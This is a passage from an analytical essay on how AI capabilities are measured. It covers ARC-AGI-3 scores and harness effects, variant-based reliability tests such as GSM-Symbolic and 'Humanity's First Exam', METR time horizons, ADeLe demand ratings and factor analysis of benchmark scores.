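In the spring, models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 looked like evidence of a basic weakness. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 games and found three common failures. In one, a model correctly saw what a single action did but formed a false theory of the game as a whole. Models also dropped correct hypotheses or kept wrong ones. In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called GPT-5.6's score of 7.8% "scandalous". Less than two months later, Astra scored 62.7%.

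Part of the weakness came from the test, in which OpenAI's models lost their private reasoning after every move. A person who forgot their thoughts that often would probably abandon good ideas too, but forgetting is less likely to explain why the models stuck with bad ones.

The clearest evidence comes from giving the same model more help. OpenAI's two settings had already raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games to 38.3%. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model reached 95.35% with Schema, the harness that makes a model write its theory of a game as a program. If a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues reran it at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, which raised the score somewhat. NVIDIA (2026) reports raising Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% with its own agent system.

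These results are from harnesses that their makers could adjust to the public games. ARC Prize had already found that such adjustment can make results misleading. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. With one such harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. The model could evidently read the grid and carry out a good strategy, but the harness supplied a strategy for only some of the games. Astra's 99.9% is stronger evidence of general ability because Astra achieved it on semi-private games, using memory features that OpenAI offers for any task.

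The harness can't account for all of the improvement, because scores in the standard harness also rose, from 0.5% in March to 81.2% in November. The models themselves had become much better, either at learning unfamiliar games in general or only at games of this kind, if developers generated lookalikes and trained on them. ARC Prize warned at the launch that developers might do this. The new mechanics in the private games make it harder to prepare for them, but the scores alone can't rule out such training. Tests with other hidden rules, such as the randomly generated worlds that eggsyntax planned, would help show which kind of improvement it was.

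The low scores were sound evidence that those models couldn't play these games in that set-up, but poor evidence of a limit on language models in general. Anyone who inferred such a limit had to revise that conclusion within six months.

### Is the scoring fair?

Some critics thought the scoring was designed to make AI look bad. *momom2's shortform* compares it to p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. The complaint is that the baseline comes only from people who succeeded, so human scores are bound to be high, while any system that does worse loses marks steeply.

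The critics have a point about the baseline, even after ARC Prize lowered it from the second-best player to the median. The median includes only people who finished the level, and many didn't. OpenAI estimates from the published game records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% looks somewhat below average by that measure, but very poor next to a baseline of 100%. ARC Prize can fairly answer that its testers were ordinary members of the public and that it wants to know whether AI can learn as well as people who succeed. That is a sensible target, but labelling it "human" on a chart will mislead readers who take it to mean the average person.

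Squaring also hides how much of a game a system completed. In a game with five levels, a system that finishes four at human speed scores 66.7%, while one that finishes all five with twice as many actions as a human scores 25%. Very low scores are even harder to interpret. If every game had five levels, a system could score 0.5% by finishing the first level at human speed in one game out of 13 and no levels in the rest, or by finishing the first level of every game with about 3.7 times as many actions as a human.

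ARC Prize squares the ratio of human actions to the system's actions because otherwise a system that took twice as many actions as a person would get half marks, which would make brute force look too good. Readers can count the completed levels by watching the replays it publishes of the public games, but it would be simpler to print the share of levels completed next to the efficiency score. Readers need that share to judge whether a model can work out a new game at all, and they need the efficiency score if every mistake will have consequences for them.

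The games may also test exploration more than reasoning. A contest held before the launch gives this some support. The winner, StochasticGoose, was a small image-processing network that learned which actions would change the picture, and it scored 12.58% on three hidden games. The leading language models scored under 1% on the full set when it came out. The scores aren't directly comparable because the games were different, but the contest shows that a program can make progress by exploring well, with very little reasoning.

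The test deliberately includes exploration, and choosing an informative action takes reasoning. Astra used half as many actions as people did, which it could hardly have done by acting at random. Failures are harder to interpret, because a model that loses may have explored badly, misunderstood what it saw or planned poorly, and the score is the same in each case. Giving the model the rules and letting it play again would separate some of these causes, as DiG-bench did with its own hidden-rule games.

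### A standard that keeps moving

AI systems have now come close to the maximum score on all three editions, and each time a harder edition has followed or is planned. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test the ability to come up with new ideas, which ARC Prize thinks current models still lack. Critics see this as raising the standard after each success, so that no result could ever persuade a sceptic that machines reason in general.

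ARC Prize replies that the benchmark is meant to change, because each edition measures the remaining gap between AI and people, and that gap changes as AI improves. New editions also help with leaks, since every test of a commercial model exposes the semi-private tasks a little more. ARC Prize had also said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't prove a system was AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of what people do.

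It is reasonable to replace a test that no longer separates good systems, but it would be unfair to treat failure on it as strong evidence and success as none. When ARC Prize published its human results in the spring, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." If people's lead on these games was evidence that AI lacked general intelligence, then losing that lead has to be some evidence that AI has it.

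ARC Prize largely accepts this and calls Astra's results "meaningful progress towards generalization". It would be easier to hold everyone to such judgements if they made them beforehand. Before ARC-AGI-4 appears, its designers and their critics could write down what a high score would show, which harnesses would count, and what they would conclude if a model went from 1% to 100% within a year.

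## Humanity's First Exam: repeated tries and close variants

ARC-AGI tests whether a system can work out something unfamiliar. Other researchers test whether a model can solve simple, familiar kinds of problem every time, whatever the details. If a model adds up one shopping bill correctly and gets the next one wrong, the first bill may have been in its training data, or the model may be able to add up bills in general, but not reliably.

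### Forerunners: kiwis and Alice's sisters

Two studies that began in 2024 introduced the method, though the models they tested are now long out of date. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school math word problems, and turned each into a template. They filled in new names and numbers to make 50 versions of each question, and tested 25 language models on all 5,000. They also made harder versions with two extra conditions, and versions with an added clause meant to be irrelevant. The table gives four models' scores.

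| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing the numbers in the problems lowered scores more than changing the names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models can't reason logically and instead imitate steps from their training data. But GPT-4o's score barely fell when the names and numbers changed, so that part of the evidence didn't support such a general claim.

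The new versions were also slightly harder. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals. When they retested 20 of the models, allowing for dependence between versions of the same question, only eight showed a statistically significant change. The larger numbers could account for half of those changes. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* had already criticised the original statistics, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results aren't significant under that post's assumptions.

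The irrelevant clauses caused the largest drops. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but models often subtracted the five small kiwis. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the test with 945 new questions of this kind and found a similar drop. GPT-5.5 then classified only 117 of the added clauses as clearly irrelevant, and on those questions GPT-4o and two newer models lost at most two points.

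A reader might assume that the small kiwis were mentioned because they should be left out. But a model did the sorting, so it may have thrown out some clauses that mislead models but not people. Ambiguity also can't explain every mistake. One question asked what Liam should pay now and mentioned that prices were 10% lower last year, and o1-preview took 10% off.

The other forerunner is a one-line puzzle that asks how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has N brothers and M sisters. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, changed only the two numbers, keeping both at seven or below, and ran each version at least 30 times. GPT-4 solved one version nearly every time and another almost never, though its 48% average alone would suggest an ability that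 was unreliable on every version.

They then asked a different question about the same family. Models that failed the original could say how many girls there were in total, which is also M + 1, so they could count Alice among the girls. The models may have had trouble taking the brother's point of view, but that can't explain why some numbers were so much harder than others, since every version of the puzzle requires it.

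Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet a month after the puzzle became public. The model solved the puzzle almost perfectly but did badly on a similar, unpublished one that had both Alice and a brother called Bob. Nezhurina and colleagues produced the same pattern by training a small model on the original puzzle, which shows that a leak could have caused Claude's result.

Models that reason at length did better but still had weak spots. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97% on a benchmark of competition mathematics but 59% on a version of the puzzle about friends. However, all these puzzles are closely related, so we can infer little from them about how common such weak spots are.

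### How the exam was built

In Humanity's First Exam, published in November 2026, Kelly and colleagues at Google looked for models' weak spots across 20 kinds of elementary task, such as counting objects, sorting lists and reading charts. They wrote "seed" prompts that were easy to explain, needed no expertise and on which a failure would look absurd. They kept a seed only if at least one of five leading models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They then wrote four variants of each seed and kept a variant only if at least one of seven models failed it.

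This produced 315 families of five prompts. Four people who hadn't worked on a seed tried to solve it with pen and paper, without a calculator or a search engine. The researchers removed 64 families because fewer than three of the four people solved the seed, and another 115 because of problems such as ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers or variants that changed the task. They then dropped one variant from each remaining family, which left 136 families of four, or 544 prompts. In 79 of the families, the prompts include an image.

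In one family, the task in the seed prompt is to name the colour of the second letter in each word of a sentence. In the variants, the task is to name the colours of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, every vowel in a phrase, or the second consonant of each word on a whiteboard. These prompts differ more than the versions of Alice's puzzle do. Finding a second consonant takes an extra step, so the four prompts may not be equally hard.

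### Counting the tries

Kelly and colleagues ran each prompt six times on each of 18 models, without tools. To estimate pass@4 (at least one success in four tries) and pass^4 (four successes in four) from six runs, the researchers calculated what would happen if someone picked four of the six at random. If c of n runs are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, the formulas are:

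pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If a model solves a prompt in five of six runs, its pass@1, the score for a single try, is 83%. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six runs. All 15 include a right answer, so pass@4 is 100%. Only five leave out the wrong answer, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%.

| Right answers in six runs | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
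| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 7% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 93% | 0% |
| 1 | 17% | 67% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With only six runs, the figure for one prompt is rough. A model with a steady 83% chance of success would get four tries in a row right about 48% of the time, not 33%. The errors tend to cancel out over many prompts, because such a model will sometimes get all six runs right.

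Family pass^4 is the chance that all 16 tries succeed, four on each of the four prompts. It is the product of the four prompts' pass^4 scores. If a model solves three prompts on every try and the fourth in five of six tries, its family pass^4 is 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.33, or 33%, even though 23 of its 24 answers were right.

Family pass@4 is the chance that at least one of the 16 tries succeeds. This is a very lenient standard, because a model that solves one prompt in half its runs and never solves the other three still scores 100%.

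### Text, images and more reasoning

The top five models got 96% to 98% of prompts right on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% on family pass^4. The table includes two of those five and three lower-ranked models.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
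| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 is less than seven points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try and more than 29 points behind on 16 tries. The gap widens mostly because small failure rates add up, as they did in the Tower of Hanoi.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture and miscounting objects. In 8% of wrong answers, a model solved the familiar version of a question and missed the changed detail, for example by giving the textbook answer to an altered riddle. A language model assigned these causes after reading one failed answer for each combination of model and prompt, so the percentages are approximate. A second model chose the same cause 84% of the time.

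Extra reasoning improved scores much more on text tasks than on image tasks. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its family pass^4 rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. Averaged over all 18 models, extra effort added 28.5 points on tasks with strict instructions and 1.9 points on counting objects in pictures. This is probably because a model can recheck a calculation by writing it out, but writing doesn't help if it has misread the picture. Some models got worse, such as Gemini 4 Hydrogen, whose vision score fell from 62.1% to 47.9%.

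### A missing ability or an unreliable one?

Kelly and colleagues conclude that lack of ability is rarely why leading models fail these tasks, citing family pass@4 scores of 99.3% to 100% for the top 12 models. These scores are weak evidence, because a model can get 100% for a family while failing three of its four prompts every time. The pattern of failures within families is much more informative.

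A model that lacked the skill a family requires would tend to fail all four of the family's prompts, as System B failed every question about train timetables. Gemini 4 Carbon's average pass^4 on single prompts was 93.8%. Its family pass^4 would also be about 93.8% if its failures always affected whole families, but 0.938^4, or 77.4%, if failures within a family were independent. The actual figure was 80.5%, much closer to the figure for independent failures.

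The other leading models were similar. For each of the top 12, family pass^4 was only 1.9 to 7.8 points higher than if failures on related prompts were independent. When one of these models failed any prompt in a family, it usually failed just one and solved the other three in all six runs. Failing one prompt therefore only weakly predicts failing the others in its family, which is good evidence that the models seldom lack the whole skill.

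But the failures weren't just random slips, because models from different companies often failed the same prompt. In families where at least three models failed, the worst prompt accounted for 61% of the failed runs on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures fell on a random prompt. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt. Models failed 78 of 108 runs on that prompt and 11 of 324 runs on the other three combined.

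Many failures are also consistent across repeated runs. On average, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model got wrong in all six runs, and the rest came from prompts it solved only some of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra's pass@4 and pass^4 were almost equal, so it nearly always failed about a dozen of the 544 prompts and nearly always solved the rest. Calling this unreliability is misleading, because asking Astra again would hardly ever help.

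Astra's pass@4 was 97.9% at both low and high reasoning effort, but its pass^4 rose from 90.7% at low effort to 97.5% at high effort. The extra reasoning made Astra reliable on prompts it could already solve sometimes, but did not reduce the number it could hardly ever solve.

Some failures clearly happen because a model has an ability but uses it unreliably. In 42 cases, mostly involving small models, the response reached the right result step by step but then gave a different final answer. Voting over several runs, as in the million-move Tower of Hanoi, would correct many of these slips.

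A consistent failure on one prompt may still reflect a missing ability, but a narrower one than the family is supposed to test. A model might perfectly count keys laid out on a table but fail when they are bunched on a ring. Of the failed combinations of model and prompt, 16% involved partly hidden or overlapping objects. To a person, both tasks are counting keys, but a model may need an additional skill for the second. Wason's cards and the drinking rule raised the same difficulty.

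Testers could check this by building a new family of pictures in which objects overlap, such as bunched keys, piled coins and layered leaves. If a model fails most of these but can count the same objects when they are spread out, it has trouble with overlap. If it solves most of them, something else about the original picture was probably the obstacle.

An unusually hard prompt or a wrong reference answer could also make many models fail the same variant. Wrong reference answers probably explain little, since a check of the failed answers found that only about 3% might be right. Unequal difficulty is harder to rule out. In the family where 15 models failed the same variant, the researchers had checked that the variant's logic matched that of the others, but the human testers had tried only the seed.

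### Three limits on the scores

Kelly and colleagues chose the prompts because models had failed them, so the scores don't measure how often models fail at everyday questions. Of the 18 models in the results, 16 came out after the researchers had finished collecting prompts, so the selection wasn't aimed at these models in particular. But the selection may have affected the finding about families, because the researchers accepted each variant separately once some model had failed it. This favours prompts that each contain their own trap. A family of ordinary variants might show fewer isolated failures.

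The comparison with people is also incomplete. People were right 90.8% of the time on the seeds that stayed in the exam, but each person tried a seed only once and nobody tried the variants. Someone with an independent 90.8% chance of being right on each try would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time. Real people might do better by remembering a method that worked, or worse out of boredom. Until people are tested on repeated tries and variants, it is unfair to say that models fall short of human consistency.

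People and models also had difficulty with different tasks. People did best on vision, where models did worst, and made more mistakes on logic and arithmetic. Four people were asked about a treaty from an event that never happened, and three named a real treaty. Seeds that all four people solved were no easier for models than seeds that one person missed. A task that is easy for people may therefore be hard for a model, and vice versa.

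The scores count refusals as errors. Claude Opus 5.5 refused in 1.6% of its runs, which lowered its family pass^4 from 67.4% to 63.0%. Counting them this way makes sense for a customer, who gets no answer when a model refuses. For judging ability, a refusal is better treated as no attempt, as Harding and Sharadin's account suggests. The distinction matters little here, because refusals made up only 3% of all failures and occurred only in Anthropic's models.

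### Harder reasoning with school knowledge

Humanity's First Exam uses easy tasks and requires consistency. *GENERAL365* (Liu, An and colleagues, April 2026) keeps the required knowledge at school level but makes the reasoning harder. The benchmark has 365 seed problems and 1,095 variants.

In one problem, five strangers called A to E stand in order of age, with the youngest on the left. One is 35, which is 16 less than the combined ages of the other four, and two are 12. D is five years older than B. C stands next to D, A stands next to B, and E is older than A. Other clues concern clothes, shoes and home regions. The task is to find the product of C's possible ages.

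The other four ages add up to 51, so the two people who aren't 12 or 35 have a combined age of 27. Two of the region clues show that A isn't second in line. The only order of ages that then works is 10, 12, 12, 17 and 35, with A first, B second and D fourth. C can be third or fifth, so C is either 12 or 35, which makes the answer 420. The arithmetic is easy, but the solver has to keep track of several possibilities and ignore the clothes and shoes.

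The best of 26 models, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 62.8%. Google and other developers have since released stronger models. Scores were about ten points below average on problems with misleading information or rules that defy common sense, and on problems that ask for the best strategy. Liu and colleagues contrast the low scores with near-perfect results in mathematics and physics, and conclude that models' reasoning depends heavily on the subject. But the low scores are partly due to Liu and colleagues removing problems that top models solved easily. A fair comparison would need mathematics problems chosen in the same way and of similar difficulty.

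The benchmark's variety is an advantage, because success on 365 dissimilar problems would be much better evidence of general reasoning than success on 365 versions of Alice's puzzle. Liu and colleagues paired each problem with the most similar one in the set and had a model rate how alike the reasoning was, from 0 to 5. The average was 2.16, compared with 4.71 and 4.80 for two earlier reasoning benchmarks.

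As with System A and System B, the average doesn't show whether a model fails every version of some seeds or some versions of nearly every seed. Each seed has three variants, so researchers could find out by running every version several times and analysing the failures by seed, as Kelly and colleagues did.

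## Time horizons and demand scales: success as a function of difficulty

Humanity's First Exam contains only easy problems and GENERAL365 only hard ones, so neither can show where a model's success starts to fall as problems get harder, or how steeply it falls. To find out, testers have to rate the difficulty of every problem and compare the model's success at different ratings. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, rates tasks by how long they take skilled people. Another method, ADeLe, rates each problem on 18 demands.

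### Timing people, then testing models

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, began with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. One task, which takes people three seconds, is to identify which of four files is a shell script. Another, which takes eight hours, is to make a program for testing trades run about 30 times faster. METR paid professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks. It defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which is two hours if one person takes one hour and another takes four. AI agents then tried each task about eight times.

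For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, which slopes down from nearly 100% success on very short tasks to nearly zero on very long ones. With logarithms to base 2, the formula is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log2(h/t)))

Here t is the time the task takes people, and h is the model's *50% time horizon*, the task length at which it has an even chance of success. The slope, b, controls how fast success falls as tasks get longer. With a slope of 0.6, each doubling of the task's length cuts the odds of success almost in half.

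The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long a model can work on its own. When AI agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so b × log2(h/t) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. If the slope b is 0.6, the 80% horizon is 2.31 doublings below 4 hours, or about 48 minutes. If b is 0.3, it is 4.62 doublings below, or about 10 minutes.

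| Task length for people | Success with slope 0.6 | Success with slope 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 77% | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 23% | 35% |

The slope therefore measures how sharply a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. A company that wants help with one-hour jobs should prefer the model with the steeper slope, but a safety tester worried about a single success at a dangerous 16-hour job should be more concerned about the model with the shallower slope.

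Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies slopes of about 0.54 to 0.69. For GPT-5, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's figures as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which gives a slope of 0.56. Small differences in slope between models may be mostly noise. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that curves sharing one slope predicted success on unseen tasks better than curves with a separate slope for each model on 11 of 12 measures.

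METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. For a model with a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6, the formula gives a 99% horizon of a little over a minute. Checking this would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the result.

### Half the tasks, or half the tries?

A 50% success rate doesn't show whether a model has an even chance on every task or always solves the same half. METR found that on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

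Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency across 26 models. If each run had succeeded independently with the probability given by the curve, a model's runs on a task would have all succeeded or all failed in about 60% of cases, but this happened in 83%. The time a task takes people therefore leaves out much of what determines whether a particular model can do it.

The slope is also some evidence for this. If models failed only through slips that came at a constant rate per hour of human work, like the compounding errors in the Tower of Hanoi, a model with a 50% horizon of 4 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 77 minutes, roughly a third as long. Its success rate would halve with every extra 4 hours of task length. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) puts the observed ratio at about a quarter, and Kwa and colleagues' range goes down to a sixth.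 Averaging over tasks of the same length, some easy for the model and some hard, would flatten the curve in this way.

A model with a two-hour horizon is thus partly like System B, which solved every problem except those about train timetables. A tester can't tell from the horizon which two-hour tasks the model will fail. They would have to list the tasks it always fails and check whether those tasks require the same skill.

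### The latest horizons

METR has measured models from GPT-2, released in 2019, to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The figures for the two Claude Opus models come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the figure for Mythos Preview comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | METR published its result | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | March 2025 | 2 seconds |
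| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |

Kwa and colleagues estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days, or a little over four months.

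The last two horizons are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 8.5 to 55 hours for Mythos Preview. METR called the Mythos result "the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks".

METR added such tasks in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the original set, and others are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

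### Too few long tasks

Only five of the 228 tasks that METR used for Mythos Preview take people 16 hours or more. When a model fails hardly any tasks, there is little data to show where its success rate falls to 50%. In anticipation of this problem, METR had raised the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in January, but it acknowledged that the latest models could already do most of the enlarged set.

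With so few tasks, the choice of tasks also matters a great deal. *How to game the METR plot* criticizes the original set for having very few tasks lasting two to four hours, most of them from cybersecurity contests. A developer could have raised its model's horizon by training it on such contests, without improving it at anything else. METR reduces the effect of large task families by giving each of their tasks less weight, but that doesn't help if one kind of task fills most of a difficulty range.

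The trend is more reliable than any single horizon, because choosing tasks that happen to be easy raises every model's result. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data in several ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, while individual horizons changed much more. METR (2026) likewise found that correcting a mistake in its analysis reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

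### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

Human time has the advantage that testers can measure it without looking at the models' results, but they can't always measure it well. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR lacked usable human times for 29% of the 228 tasks and used values from experts instead. METR also bases its times only on successful attempts, although people failed nearly half of their attempts at the longer tasks in the original set. When ErnestScribbler took the failures into account, horizons rose by 28 to 47%.

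The choice of people to time matters even more. When METR timed contractors on some real repairs to its own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. A job that takes a contractor four hours might take a maintainer 13 to 48 minutes. METR says readers should picture a new employee or a freelancer without prior knowledge of the project. That is a fair comparison for a model that also lacks that knowledge, but it makes "four hours of work" sound more impressive than it would to a maintainer.

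Nguyen and Fithian asked whether tasks that take humans longer are also harder for AI. They estimated each task's difficulty from the pattern of models' successes and failures, then plotted it against the time humans need. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly changed. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The flat stretch mostly affects models from the time of GPT-4, but nobody knows whether there is another among tasks that take weeks.

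Outside software, the time a task takes a person can be a poor guide to whether AI will succeed at it. Ord points out that some simple spatial tasks people do quickly are hard for AI, which can also quickly do some things that would take a person an extremely long time. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own work on video understanding, where human time predicted AI success poorly, and a 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of economically useful tasks. In those areas a model's success rate may well be meaningful, but converting it into hours would add nothing.

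METR expects time horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A horizon three orders of magnitude shorter than 16 hours is about one minute. Part of any such gap comes from how researchers set the times that humans need for the tasks. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, for example, applies METR's method to other tasks, using a language model's estimates of those times. The estimates are for a researcher working without AI, whereas METR allowed some of its testers to use it.

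### Tidy tasks

METR's original tasks come with clear instructions and a program that marks the result, but most jobs have neither. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as limited resources or surroundings that change during the work. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones. METR's main answer to the objection that its tasks are tidier than real work is that models improved at about the same rate on messy and tidy tasks. This is good evidence against the view that progress is confined to tidy problems, but the horizons are still too high as a guide to ordinary work. METR later found that models did substantially worse when testers judged their work as a whole than when a program marked it.

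The November update tested judgment more directly. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Measuring judgment requires tasks that call for it, even though staff opinions are harder to check than automated scores and judges may disagree about what is useful.

A long time horizon is therefore good evidence that a model can do hard, clearly specified work within the broad area of software, but it gives very little evidence about how many other areas the model can handle.

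### Eighteen ratings for each problem

A puzzle about folded paper and a question about tax law might both take a person ten minutes, so they would count as equally difficult if difficulty were measured by human time. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), by Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, proposes separate scales for demands including attention, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and several kinds of knowledge. Each scale runs from 0, for a negligible demand, to 5+, for a demand beyond the highest example in the raters' written instructions.

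The resulting collection, called ADeLe for "annotated demand levels", has 16,108 text problems from 63 tasks in 20 public benchmarks, according to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026). Each problem has 18 ratings. A language model produced all 289,944 ratings because there were far too many to collect by hand. Zhou and colleagues had people check the ratings, partly by the Delphi method, in which experts revise their judgments after seeing each other's. The team then profiled 15 language models.

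To find a model's ability on one demand scale, testers plot its success rate against the level of that demand. The ability is the level at which success falls to 50%, much like a time horizon. The curve measures that ability fairly only if the other demands stay low enough. A question that needs expert chemistry often needs difficult reasoning too, so a model that fails it may still know the chemistry.

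The kiwi problem from GSM-Symbolic shows why a profile can be more useful than an average. Its arithmetic is easy, but the solver has to ignore the size of five kiwis. The table rates the problem and an imaginary model on three of the demands, using invented levels.

| Demand | Level the problem needs | Model's ability |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative reasoning | 1 | 4 |
| Everyday knowledge | 1 | 4 |
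| Picking out relevant information | 3 | 2 |

Suppose each curve is logistic with a slope of 1.5 per level. The model has about a 99% chance each of handling the arithmetic and the knowledge, but only an 18% chance of ignoring the small kiwis. If it needs all three and they are independent, it solves the problem about 18% of the time. Averaging the three abilities and the three demands first would give an ability of 3.3 against a demand of 1.7, and a predicted success rate of 92%.

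Real demands may not combine this simply. Zhou and colleagues instead trained a program to predict from the 18 ratings whether a model would solve a problem. It predicted better than programs that used the problem's text, especially on tasks and benchmarks that weren't in its training data. This is relevant evidence of general ability, because if success on some tasks predicts success on quite different ones with similar demands, the model probably isn't relying on a separate trick for each benchmark.

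But those tasks were new only to the program making the predictions. All 20 benchmarks were public, so the language models may have trained on any of them. If contamination raised a model's scores about equally everywhere, its profile would predict well but still overstate its ability on unpublished problems.

The ratings can also miss what makes a problem hard for a particular model. Every version of the puzzle about Alice's brother would get nearly the same 18 ratings, so a profile couldn't have predicted GPT-4's very uneven results on them. If a model does far better on a benchmark than its profile predicts, testers should look for leaked answers, and if it does far worse, they should look for a demand that the scales leave out.

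Before testing any model, designers can use the ratings to check whether a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. They might also find that nearly all its problems are at the same level, and so can separate models only within a narrow range of ability.

### Does one general factor explain the scores?

ADeLe's 18 ratings would be no better than one if a model that was good at one demand were always equally good at the others. Researchers study how abilities vary together with factor analysis, a method psychologists developed for intelligence tests. They make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, calculate how strongly the columns correlate, and look for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would explain the correlations. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman used the idea to argue that people have a general intelligence, which he called *g*.

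*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) defines the equivalent for AI as the first principal component of the table. This is the weighted sum of the benchmark scores, put on a common scale, that captures as much of the variation between models as a single number can.

Most recent studies find that this number accounts for much of the variation in models' scores. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounts for 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70% for another collection, although up to three factors explained more variance than random data would produce. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews an earlier study of only 29 models that found separate factors for comprehension,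 language modelling and reasoning. It also describes a study in which a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance and a second factor combined reading, writing and specialised knowledge.

Even if the general factor accounts for 75% of the variance in a benchmark's scores, predictions from that factor will still have a typical error of 10 points when the scores have a standard deviation of 20. A single number is a poor summary of a model like Inkling 2 Small, which did very well on the first edition of ARC and very badly on the third.

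### Correlation across models

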